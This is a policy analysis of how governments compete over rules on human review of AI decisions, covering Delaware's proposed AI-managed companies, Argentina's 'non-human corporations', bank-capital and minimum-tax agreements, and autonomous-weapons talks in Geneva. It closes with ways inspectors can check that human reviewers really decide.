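So far, lawmakers have weakened human review more than relocating firms have. Britain changed its law, the EU has delayed Article 14 and may relax Article 22, and California's privacy agency narrowed its rules, all without a notable departure of employers or lenders over human review. It is less clear that lawmakers acted because they feared such departures. The British and European arguments for the changes were mostly about slow growth and the cost of using AI, and a government could worry about both even if no firm could leave.

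Brazil's 2018 data protection law gave people the right to have a person review automated decisions, but a presidential decree that December removed the requirement that the reviewer be human. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but the review can be automated.

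Business groups made similar arguments against California's SB 947, and the legislature cut the notices and left out contractors but kept human review. The final votes were 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Newsom presenting the state's latest AI laws as proof that "California continues to lead". The federal government could still interfere, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation, which he defended as necessary to win the race for AI.

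EU data law also limits how far Britain can loosen its rule on human review. British companies can receive personal data from the EU without extra legal steps only while the European Commission considers British data protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission renewed its finding of equivalence in December 2025, after the new Act, and the renewal lasts until December 2031. A British government that abolished human review would put that finding at risk. If the EU relaxes Article 22, however, Britain will have more room to loosen its own rule again.

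## Argentina, Delaware and the competition to register AI-run companies

Rules on firing and lending are hard to escape because they depend on where the worker or borrower is. Company law is much easier to escape because a firm can usually choose which state's or country's company law applies to it by filing a form, without moving its staff or customers. In 2026 Argentina and Delaware both drew up plans for AI-run companies, and Delaware's Secretary of State said the fees would be good for the state's budget.

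### Choosing a company's legal home

American courts follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company is registered governs the relations between the company, its owners and its managers. That law determines who can be a director, how the owners vote and whether they are liable for the company's debts. A restaurant chain with all its kitchens in Ohio can register in Delaware to have Delaware law govern these matters, but Ohio law still applies to its hygiene, wages and sales tax.

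States seldom impose their own governance rules on companies registered elsewhere. California has tried to apply some of its shareholder voting rules to companies that do most of their business there, but in 2005 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply them to a company registered in Delaware.

Rules requiring humans to hold company office are usually part of company law, so firms can choose among them by choosing where to register. Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human, but it allows a limited liability company (LLC) to be managed by another company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) cite a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argues that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge.

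A firm can also keep its human directors and let AI make the daily decisions. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices and hired the staff since April 2026. The shop didn't need a new kind of company to do this.

In the European Union, the *Centros* judgment of 1999 made it much easier for businesses to choose which country's company law to register under. A Danish couple wanted to trade in Denmark without putting up the 200,000 kroner of capital that Danish law required, so they registered their company in Britain, which had no minimum for private companies. The company did no business in Britain, and Denmark refused to register a branch. The EU's highest court ruled that this refusal violated the company's freedom to set up in another member state. It held that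 avoiding the Danish rule was not in itself an abuse, but left countries free to act against fraud.

Many firms then did the same. Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner counted more than 67,000 private companies that people from other EU countries set up in Britain between 2003 and 2006, over 41,000 of them from Germany. In 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needs only one euro of capital. Denmark introduced a one-krone type in 2014 but abolished it in 2019, after many such companies left taxes unpaid. Governments can therefore reverse such loosening, at least when it costs them tax revenue.

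Under the EU Court of Justice's *Centros* ruling, if one EU country allowed AI systems to manage companies, the others would probably have to let those companies trade, unless they could justify a restriction. The ruling doesn't protect companies registered in Delaware or Argentina.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

President Javier Milei's government has sent Argentina's Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations". *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents or robots would run these companies, which could sign contracts and hold assets. They could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any.

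The most independent version resembles a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose rules run as software on a blockchain (a record shared among many computers). It still needs a human legal representative, who acts for the company whenever the law requires a person's signature, and a human promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Stanciuc takes these details from lawyers' analyses of the draft.

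The promoter's role is a requirement that a human be answerable, and it could be expensive. If the company signs a $2 million contract for computing as part of its formation and can't pay, the creditor could pursue the promoter's house and savings, which a shareholder in an ordinary company would not normally risk. But the duty covers obligations at formation, so it may not help someone the company harms three years later.

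The legal representative has less power than the title suggests. If an AI agent negotiates a sale of land and the representative signs the deed, a human has taken part in the sale but may not have decided anything. A representative who can be liable for the deed has a reason to read it, but one who acts for 500 companies may not have time to.

### What people would do in a Delaware AIC

Delaware's plan began with a 2025 legislative resolution. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then formed a subcommittee to design a "sandbox", a supervised test, for AI agents and their use in corporate governance. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the resulting 36-page draft dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

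An AI agent would be the AIC's manager and conduct its business. The draft defines such an agent as software that acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention", so no human has to approve ordinary decisions. Each AIC has one owner, called the member. The general rules allow the member to be a person or a Delaware company, but only companies and similar bodies can apply during the test, so an entrepreneur would first have to form one. One AIC can't own another directly, but the draft doesn't appear to stop it from owning an ordinary company that owns another AIC.

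People would still have some authority. The member can change the AI agent, replace it or dissolve the company. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that the measure could let agents file and defend lawsuits, but under the June text only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name to enforce its rights.

The member must also name a living person as its representative, whose contact details go to the registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for the company. The representative agrees that people can sue them in Delaware over the AIC's business, but the draft doesn't make them liable for the company's debts. The strictest presence requirement applies to the registered agent, which must have a person generally present in its Delaware office during business hours.

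The draft is more detailed on stop authority. An applicant must swear that it can technically terminate the agent and describe how it would quickly end any unauthorised activity. The Secretary of State, who administers the test, can suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to suspect illegal conduct or harm to the state's residents. If the company loses its AI manager, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. A member with no staff who understand the business might find it difficult to run.

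### Oversight, exemptions and disclosure

A committee would decide who can take part, normally within 30 days. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice. An applicant would list the Delaware laws, regulations or licences it wants to avoid, and the committee could waive any of them except criminal and consumer protection laws, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. An AIC could not be a bank.

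Each test can last 24 months, but the programme lasts 30, so an AIC would have to register in the first six months to get the full period. The act would expire three years after it became law unless the legislature extended it. According to Spotlight Delaware, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez wants to make the new company form a permanent part of Delaware law if the test goes well.

During the test an AIC could deal only with other "entities", and the draft excludes individuals from that term. It couldn't sell a sofa to a consumer, for example, but it could sell a thousand to a hotel company. Before dealing with a customer or supplier, it must disclose:

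- the owner's name, contact details and registration number;
- the owner's protection from liability;
- the fact that Delaware doesn't endorse the product;
- the date when the test will end;
- where to complain.

The company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase, and its public certificate of formation must state that an AI agent manages it. The public would learn much less about the company's performance because, as Quinn notes, many of the records companies give regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The draft also bars court appeals against the committee's decisions.

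### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

The owner of an ordinary LLC can normally lose only what they put in, but courts sometimes make owners pay if they treated the company as a mere tool. The Delaware draft would protect an AIC's owner from such claims if the company was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the alleged act. The AIC must be able to pay its debts and have enough capital for its business. It must hold at least the minimum cash that the Secretary of State sets, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum.

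Suppose the minimum is $250,000. An AIC with $600,000 in cash and $200,000 in debts passes these balance-sheet tests, since its cash exceeds the $450,000 total of its debts and the minimum. Its agent then makes a careless mistake that causes $5 million of damage. The company has $400,000 left after its other debts, so without insurance the victims would recover 8% of their loss.

One clause might change this result by requiring the owner to add money whenever it is needed to keep the company adequately capitalised, a duty that creditors can enforce. A $5 million judgment would leave the AIC far short, so the victims could argue that the owner must make up the difference. But another clause protects the owner from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because they own it. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

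The protection also fails if the owner used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or allowed it to do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. This gives the owner a reason to monitor the agent. An owner who never checked could be liable if a furniture company started speculating in oil, but faces much less risk from ignoring careless decisions within the furniture business.

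Many laws depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft sensibly presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can work out, and that it intended whatever a prudent person would have foreseen. A victim could therefore hold the company responsible for deception without proving anything about the agent's mind.

Supporters think a legal form would make AI agents more accountable. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the subcommittee, told its members in June that agents were already trading with no clear party to hold responsible. Arbel (2026) makes a related argument for an "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AI systems would run. The company would link each system's actions to a human owner. It would also hold the money and property that the systems need, which would give them a reason to share control only with systems that share their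 goals. Arbel expects such companies to become coherent enough to respond to the threat of liability.

But that threat can't exceed what the company and its insurer could lose. An AI system that controls $400,000 would lose little more from a $50 million accident than from a $500,000 one. A higher capital minimum or compulsory insurance would help, but either would make the charter less attractive to the firms Delaware hopes to register.

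Law professors have mostly criticized Delaware's plan over liability. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker of Berkeley considers the owner's protection too generous and poorly justified. In WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia says that Delaware has no overall plan for the consequences. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem".

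### Why Delaware wants the business

Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. The site also reports that the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X in April that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and that Governor Matt Meyer replied, "On it!"

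AICs would have to be very popular to matter much to Delaware's budget. The draft sets their annual tax at $1,000, so 20,000 of them would bring in $20 million, or 1% of what the state now gets from companies. Officials may care more about keeping Delaware's position as the usual place for companies to register. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this".

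Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay announced the plan in Fortune in July 2026, arguing that any attempt to ban autonomous software from doing business was unlikely to succeed. Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which turns laws and regulations into instructions for AI systems and is Delaware's partner in the project. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, since the official who would run the programme wrote the proposal with the head of the firm building it. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

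If no American state offered such a charter, some firms might register abroad. Argentina has its bill, and the Marshall Islands has let decentralised autonomous organisations register as LLCs since 2022. But a company that registers abroad and sells to Americans still has to deal with American banks and courts.

### Comer's letter and the status of the plans

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that putting AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. He asked for details of any safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and said his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. In the headline of its press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the committee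 also criticized a "lack of transparency".

Meyer's office said only that it was reviewing the letter. Patibanda-Sanchez had answered the main objection in July, when she told Bloomberg Law that Delaware was not trying to shield anyone from liability but "to define where exactly liability lands". That is partly true, since the draft makes the company itself clearly liable. But the draft also protects the owner more explicitly than current law does, and Zeberkiewicz described this protection as the incentive to take part. The letter's complaint about secrecy is consistent with the draft's exemption for records.

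Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature by November 19. Lawmakers could take it up when they return in January 2027. It needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax. Argentina's bill was before Congress in July. The table compares the two plans.

| | Argentina (most independent form) | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company | AI agents or robots | One AI agent |
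| Owners | Optional | One, which must be a Delaware company or similar body during the test |
| Required human | Legal representative and promoter | The owner's representative |
| Who can be liable besides the company | Promoter, without limit, for obligations at formation | Owner, mainly for fraud, willful lawbreaking, straying from the stated purpose or too little capital |
| Stage | Bill in Congress in July 2026 | Draft not yet introduced in November 2026 |

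### States that refuse AI legal personhood

Some American states have moved the other way. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers.

These personhood laws may not affect an AIC, because the company is the legal person and the AI agent only manages it. Ohio's bill addresses management directly, but if it followed the internal affairs doctrine, it would apply only to companies registered in Ohio. A furniture seller in Cleveland could then register in Delaware, let an AI agent manage the company and keep trading in Ohio.

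To keep AI managers out of its economy, Ohio would need a market-access condition. It could, for example, require any company that sells insurance to Ohioans, wherever it is registered, to have a human officer responsible for those sales.

### Cary, Winter and the old argument about Delaware

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether competition for registrations produces bad law. In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the SEC, accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom". Cary thought the state would favor managers at shareholders' expense, because managers usually choose where a company registers and Delaware depends on registration fees. He proposed federal minimum standards that no state could undercut.

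Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in 1977 that if Delaware let managers take advantage of shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would have to pay more to raise money, and would be easier for rivals to beat or buy. Managers would therefore prefer laws that served investors, and states would compete to offer such laws.

The evidence since then doesn't settle the matter. In 1985 Roberta Romano found that share prices tended to rise around the time companies reincorporated, mostly in Delaware. In 2001 Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar ones elsewhere. But Guhan Subramanian showed in 2004 that this advantage existed only among small companies and disappeared after 1996. Nevada protects managers more strongly than Delaware, and in 2014 Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies registered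 in Nevada were 30% to 40% more likely to have to correct their published accounts. Companies with weak controls may have chosen Nevada for its law, so the law may not have caused the errors.

Cary and Winter disagreed about managers and shareholders, but an AIC has a single owner, who chooses the AI manager. The people who need protection are outside the company. Winter's argument works for some of them, such as a bank that sees the word "AIC" and can charge more interest or ask the owner for a guarantee. But a stranger hurt by the company's mistake never agreed to deal with it and had no chance to ask for better terms. Competition between states gives the owner no reason to choose a charter that protects that stranger, so Cary's argument is stronger for strangers than it was for shareholders.

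### Departures to Texas and Nevada

Delaware now has more competition than it had in Cary's time. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion Tesla pay package, though the state's Supreme Court later restored it. SpaceX and Tesla moved their registrations to Texas in 2024. In 2025 Dropbox, Roblox and Tripadvisor moved to Nevada, and Coinbase moved to Texas. Probably a few dozen listed companies had left Delaware or planned to leave by the end of 2025.

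These numbers are small compared with the nearly 2.3 million businesses registered in Delaware, which include more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Delaware's franchise tax on a single corporation can't exceed $250,000 a year, so even if 40 companies paying the maximum left, the state would directly lose $10 million, or about 0.5% of its income from companies.

Delaware changed its law anyway in March 2025, making it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling owner. Texas followed two months later with a law that lets listed companies stop small shareholders from suing on the company's behalf. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, describes recent changes to state corporate law as a race to the bottom and blames venture capitalists and technology billionaires.

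These moves show that a state may change its law after relatively few companies relocate, although none of the moves was about keeping humans in charge. A state that gets a third of its revenue from companies has reason to respond long before many of them leave. The same dependence could make it hard for Delaware to tighten its rules for AICs once thousands have registered.

### A freight broker registered in Delaware and trading in Texas

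Suppose an AI-run company in Dallas finds trucks for businesses that need to ship goods. It arranges 20,000 loads a year and keeps $150 on each, or $3 million a year. It registers as a Delaware AIC, with an ordinary Delaware company as its owner. The draft promises access only to the market "in this State", but it lets the committee make agreements with regulators elsewhere. This example assumes that Texas raises no objection.

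An AI agent running a freight brokerage can find a truck, negotiate the price and book the load without asking anyone. But a brokerage that arranges transport between states also needs a federal licence. Delaware can't waive the federal requirements that a broker provide $75,000 of financial security and employ, as an officer, an individual with three years' relevant experience or proof that they know the rules and the industry.

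American banks must generally identify a person with significant responsibility for controlling a company before opening its first account. The Internal Revenue Service requires an individual's name before it issues a tax number. An AIC could probably name its owner's representative to both, although a bank might doubt that a person with no control over the company meets its requirement.

| Human requirement | What it depends on | Does the Delaware charter avoid it? |
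|---|---|---|
| Human directors | Registration as an ordinary corporation | Yes, though an LLC could also avoid it |
| Experienced officer | Federal broker's licence | No |
| Person who controls the company | Opening a bank account | No |
| Responsible individual | Federal tax number | No |
| Human check before software-led firing | Working in California, from July 2027 | No, if it hires there |
| Sign-off on each load | No such rule in this example | Nothing to avoid |

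If an outside director costs $30,000 a year and the licensed officer $120,000, the charter saves only the $30,000. The AIC also pays its $1,000 tax and the cost of applying. The broker could save the same $30,000 by registering as an LLC. Compared with an LLC, the new charter mainly adds stronger protection for its owner.

The broker still owes Texas tax on its business there, and Texas law covers anyone it employs in Dallas. The broker can't hire an independent driver who hasn't formed a company, because the test excludes individuals.

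Under the Delaware draft, a trucking company that deals with the broker after receiving the required notice is treated as having agreed to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery. Delaware law also governs the contract unless the parties choose otherwise. A Texas court might not enforce a choice of court the trucking company never agreed to in writing, but a small firm owed $2,000 may drop its claim before a court decides that question.

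A warehouse worker who is hurt because the agent gave the wrong weight for a load hasn't agreed to anything. The worker can sue in Texas, where the court would probably use Texas law to decide whether the broker was at fault. The broker's Delaware charter matters most if the worker wins and the broker can't pay, because the court would normally use Delaware law to decide whether the broker's owner has to pay instead.

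Texas could still require a person to sign off on every load that starts in the state. At $1.33 a decision, which is what review cost the dispatch firm, the broker would pay about $27,000 a year. Moving its registration from Delaware to Argentina would not reduce that amount, because the rule would depend on where the load starts. The broker could avoid the rule by giving up Texas, but that would cost it $3 million.

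## International agreements meant to stop competition in rules

Texas could require human sign-off on loads that start there without the consent of Delaware or Argentina. Agreements between governments matter more when the work can move elsewhere, or when a rival gains by dropping the rule. The terms an agreement needs depend on whether each government would keep its rule if it trusted the other to do the same.

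### Two governments with the same rule

Suppose two similar countries both require human sign-off in an industry that can move between them. By preventing accidents, the rule is worth $3 billion a year to each country after its costs. If only one country drops the rule, the other loses $5 billion a year of business. The country that drops it may gain the whole $5 billion, or only $2 billion if firms waste money on moving and demand tax breaks from their new host. The table shows the yearly result for each country, compared with neither having the rule.

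| | Dropping the rule alone gains $5 billion | Dropping the rule alone gains $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | $3 billion each | $3 billion each |
| Only one drops it | $5 billion for that country, −$2 billion for the other | $2 billion for that country, −$2 billion for the other |
| Both drop it | $0 each | $0 each |

With a $5 billion gain, each country does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does. It gets $5 billion instead of $3 billion if the other keeps the rule, and zero instead of a $2 billion loss if the other drops it. So both drop it, and each ends up $3 billion worse off than if both had kept it, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than $2 billion a year for dropping the rule would solve this, but a promise to keep it would not, because each country gains by breaking the promise.

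With a $2 billion gain, a country does better to keep the rule if it trusts the other to keep it, and drops the rule only if it fears the other will. Economists call this an assurance game. On these numbers, a country should keep the rule if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. The agreement does not need penalties, but each country needs good evidence of what the other will do, and a single postponed deadline could lead both to drop the rule.

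In practice, it is hard to tell whether a government is responding to its rivals, because one that wants to drop a rule for domestic reasons can always say that it is waiting for them.

### Bank capital and the wait for Washington

The Basel Committee brings together bank regulators from the main financial centres to agree on minimum standards. After the 2008 financial crisis, it rewrote the rules on how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) banks must hold against their trading. The committee published the new standard in 2016 and softened it in 2019, when it estimated that trading capital would rise by about 22% on average. With that increase, a bank that held €10 billion against its trading would need another €2.2 billion. If that capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the bank pays €110 million a year that a rival in a country yet to adopt the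 standard doesn't.

These rules don't require human approval of anything, but they show what governments do with an expensive rule when their competitors hesitate.

| | First start date in its own plans | What happened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | January 2025 | Postponed twice, to January 2027 | Delays elsewhere, especially in the United States |
| Britain | January 2025 | Postponed to January 2027, and to January 2028 for banks that use their own risk models | Uncertainty about American plans |
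| United States | July 2025 | Regulators gave up the 2023 proposal and promised a new one | Objections from American banks and politicians |

The EU doubted that other countries would apply the trading rules, so its law let the European Commission postpone them by up to two years to protect European banks' competitiveness. The Commission postponed them for the full two years, and in November 2025 it began consulting on temporary measures to limit their effect once they start. The Basel Committee had wanted the standard in place by 2019, so Europe will be about eight years late.

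Britain and the EU acted as if they were in an assurance game, since both prepared the rules and said they were waiting for the United States. The American delay had little to do with them. American banks campaigned against the 2023 proposal, arguing that it went further than Basel required and would make loans more expensive, and no promise from Britain or the EU would have answered that objection.

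European banks wanted a delay too, so the American delay may also have been a convenient excuse. Canada and Japan applied the trading rules in 2024, and Switzerland did so in January 2025, without waiting for the United States.

The Basel Committee reviews whether its members follow the standards and publishes a grade, but it can't fine anyone. In 2014 it graded the EU's version of some earlier capital rules "materially non-compliant". The EU had exempted many trades with ordinary companies from one of those rules, which was part of the reason for the grade, and it kept the exemption afterwards.

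### A tax that another country will collect

The global minimum tax has a built-in penalty. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. If a group pays less in one country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

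Suppose a German group earns €100 million a year in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there and owes another €10 million to bring its tax up to 15%. (A real group would owe a bit less, because the rules exempt some profit linked to staff and buildings.) Germany collects that €10 million unless the low-tax country raises its own rate to 15%, in which case that country collects it and the group's total bill stays the same. The low rate therefore costs the country €10 million a year without attracting any companies.

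Several low-tax places therefore introduced taxes of their own. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups from 2025, and the United Arab Emirates started a 15% top-up tax the same year. Each had reason to do this as long as it believed that some larger country would otherwise collect the money, even if it doubted that all the others would cooperate.

The United States never adopted this system. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied parts of it to American companies, but dropped the idea after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups. In January 2026 the more than 140 countries behind the minimum tax accepted this exemption as a "side-by-side" arrangement. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, other countries no longer collect the top-up on an American group's profits in low-tax countries,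 though a low-tax country can still collect its own top-up on profits earned there.

The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it is based roughly on the average rate a group pays abroad. If an American group earns €100 million taxed at 5% and another €100 million taxed at 25%, its average rate is 15%, so it would usually owe no further US tax. A country with a 5% rate can therefore attract American groups again if it does not charge them its own top-up tax. A German group would still not benefit from the low rate. The participating countries plan to review the effects by 2029.

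The penalty worked on countries that couldn't retaliate. The United States, which could, got an exemption for its companies, while the rules stayed in place for most others.

### What a rule about human decisions could borrow

Both agreements set a minimum standard and let countries exceed it, which is easier than agreeing on identical rules. A minimum for human authority might require that a person be able to stop an automated system in certain industries, and any country could go further and require that a person approve the system's decisions. No country could gain business by going below the minimum, though countries with stricter rules could still lose business to those that only meet it.

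Other countries could also charge firms for missing reviews, much as they collect missing tax. Sign-off cost the dispatch firm $1.60 a decision, including the business it lost through delay. If a country charged $1.60 for every unreviewed decision about trucks on its roads, the firm would save nothing on those decisions by moving its desk abroad. The host country might then prefer to require the reviews, since it would at least get the reviewers' jobs.

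A tax authority can start from a company's audited accounts, but a charge on unreviewed decisions would depend on the firm's own count of how many a person had reviewed, which is easy to fake. Reading each country's laws, as the Basel Committee's reviewers largely do, wouldn't reveal false counts. Inspectors would have to examine how people make the decisions, as port inspectors examine the ship as well as its certificates.

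### Weapons that can't wait for approval

An army doesn't need customers in the country it is fighting, so nobody can withhold market access from it. Governments can refuse to sell it computer chips and other parts, but smugglers get around these bans, and the largest military powers make many of their own.

Some attacks also leave too little time for a person to approve every shot. Suppose a warship detects ten missiles 20 kilometres away, travelling at 900 metres a second. They will arrive in 22 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot could approve only four in that time. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could select and fire at such targets on their own under human supervision. The crew decides when to switch the weapon on and can stop it, much as people do with high-speed share trading systems.

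Hurried human approval may not help much. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile system in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the identification and shot down the jet, killing both people aboard.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy doesn't prohibit the military from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's directive on these weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects.

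The NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI and national security until 2021, justified this approach by arguing that a person who authorises an attack on a target or group of targets can remain accountable without overseeing every later step. The commission opposed a global ban, partly because it saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures, and in the assurance game such doubt about others is a reason not to keep the rule.

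Armies have some reason to keep human control over weapons even without an agreement, since a weapon that nobody can stop may kill their own side. This gives them more reason to keep the power to stop a weapon than to require human sign-off before it acts, which slows them down in battle.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating rules at once.

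*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding. Nine days later, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a Pentagon memo set out steps towards an Autonomous Warfare Command that would start work by October 2027.

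The governments' expert group had already agreed on a description of the weapons in September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without intervention by a human operator, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Whether the description covers a weapon depends largely on who picks the target. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair distinguishes a category of targets from a specific group that military personnel have chosen. The description covers a weapon that officers send to find and destroy any tanks in an area, because the system chooses which ones to attack. It may not cover a weapon sent against a particular formation of tanks that officers have identified themselves.

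The group also agreed that the use of these weapons requires control and human judgement, but its members mean different things by that. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important and said that each state should decide what form it takes. Turkey said for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct control. In its view, a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has authorised.

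A government could therefore accept the agreed text without changing any of its weapons. Before the group adopted the text, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked it to retain two more specific safeguards that were in the draft. One would allow only a human to change a weapon's targets and mission limits, and the other would require a way to deactivate the weapon. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body concerned with the laws of war, calls for a binding treaty that would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

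Austria complained in September that a few delegations had forced deletions and sometimes fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still considered the text a good basis for negotiation. That may be right, since governments with an agreed description at least know which weapons a future rule would cover.

### Human control in agreements on civilian AI

Governments have made even less progress on civilian AI, though the promises are sometimes broader. The table compares a treaty, a set of company commitments and a British proposal.

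| | Council of Europe convention (2024) | White House accord (29 September 2026) | Proposed Manchester Compact (30 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Oversight suited to the context and risk | No human approval of decisions among the steps with published deadlines | Humans must always keep control of AI systems |
| Members | Countries that ratify it, including some outside Europe | Leading American AI companies | None yet, but Britain will propose it to the G20 |
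| Force | Binding, with much left to each country | Voluntary | None yet |
| Checking | Countries report to a conference of members | Outside auditors hired by the companies | Independent experts |

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the convention as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. It quotes the treaty's official explanation, which describes the principles as deliberately drafted "at a high level of generality". The convention covers public authorities but lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national defence. A country could meet its duty of oversight by requiring human sign-off, by giving a person authority to stop the system, or perhaps by something weaker, so the treaty does little to stop countries from competing by setting weaker rules.

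The White House accord is a domestic agreement between President Trump and AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). It could have effects abroad because the companies sell their systems worldwide. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could check whether a company follows those standards, but audits won't reserve any decisions for people unless the standards do.

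The British proposal has the strongest wording. In one of four principles, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asks countries to ensure that AI does what people want and that they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This calls for people to be able to stop an AI, but doesn't require them to approve its decisions. The other three principles are openness about risks, independent checks and AI that benefits the public.

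Burnham wants to agree the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia. The G20 works by consensus and has no power to punish a member, so an agreement there could provide assurance but not enforcement. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

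Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne, an MP on the committee, raised a difficulty with relying on the labs' goodwill. Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in a report by METR, an outside evaluator, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Competition can therefore hinder outside checks as well as the rules themselves.

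### Checking that a human decided

A record that someone pressed "approve" doesn't show whether they read anything first, but an inspector can still learn a lot from staffing. If the dispatch firm reported 10,000 reviews a day but employed five reviewers for eight hours each, they would have about 14 seconds per decision. A review is supposed to take two minutes, so most of the reviews could not have been done properly. Adequate staffing wouldn't prove that the reviews were done properly, though, because reviewers could spend two minutes on a decision without reading anything.

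A better test is to plant mistakes. Suppose an inspector slips 100 bad decisions into the firm's queue over several weeks and reviewers catch 50. Their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Someone who approves everything unread would catch none. The test costs little and works even if the firm's records are false, provided the reviewers can't recognise the planted cases. The inspector needs access to the firm's systems, which a country can demand as a condition of a licence, but it may need another government's help if the reviewers work abroad.

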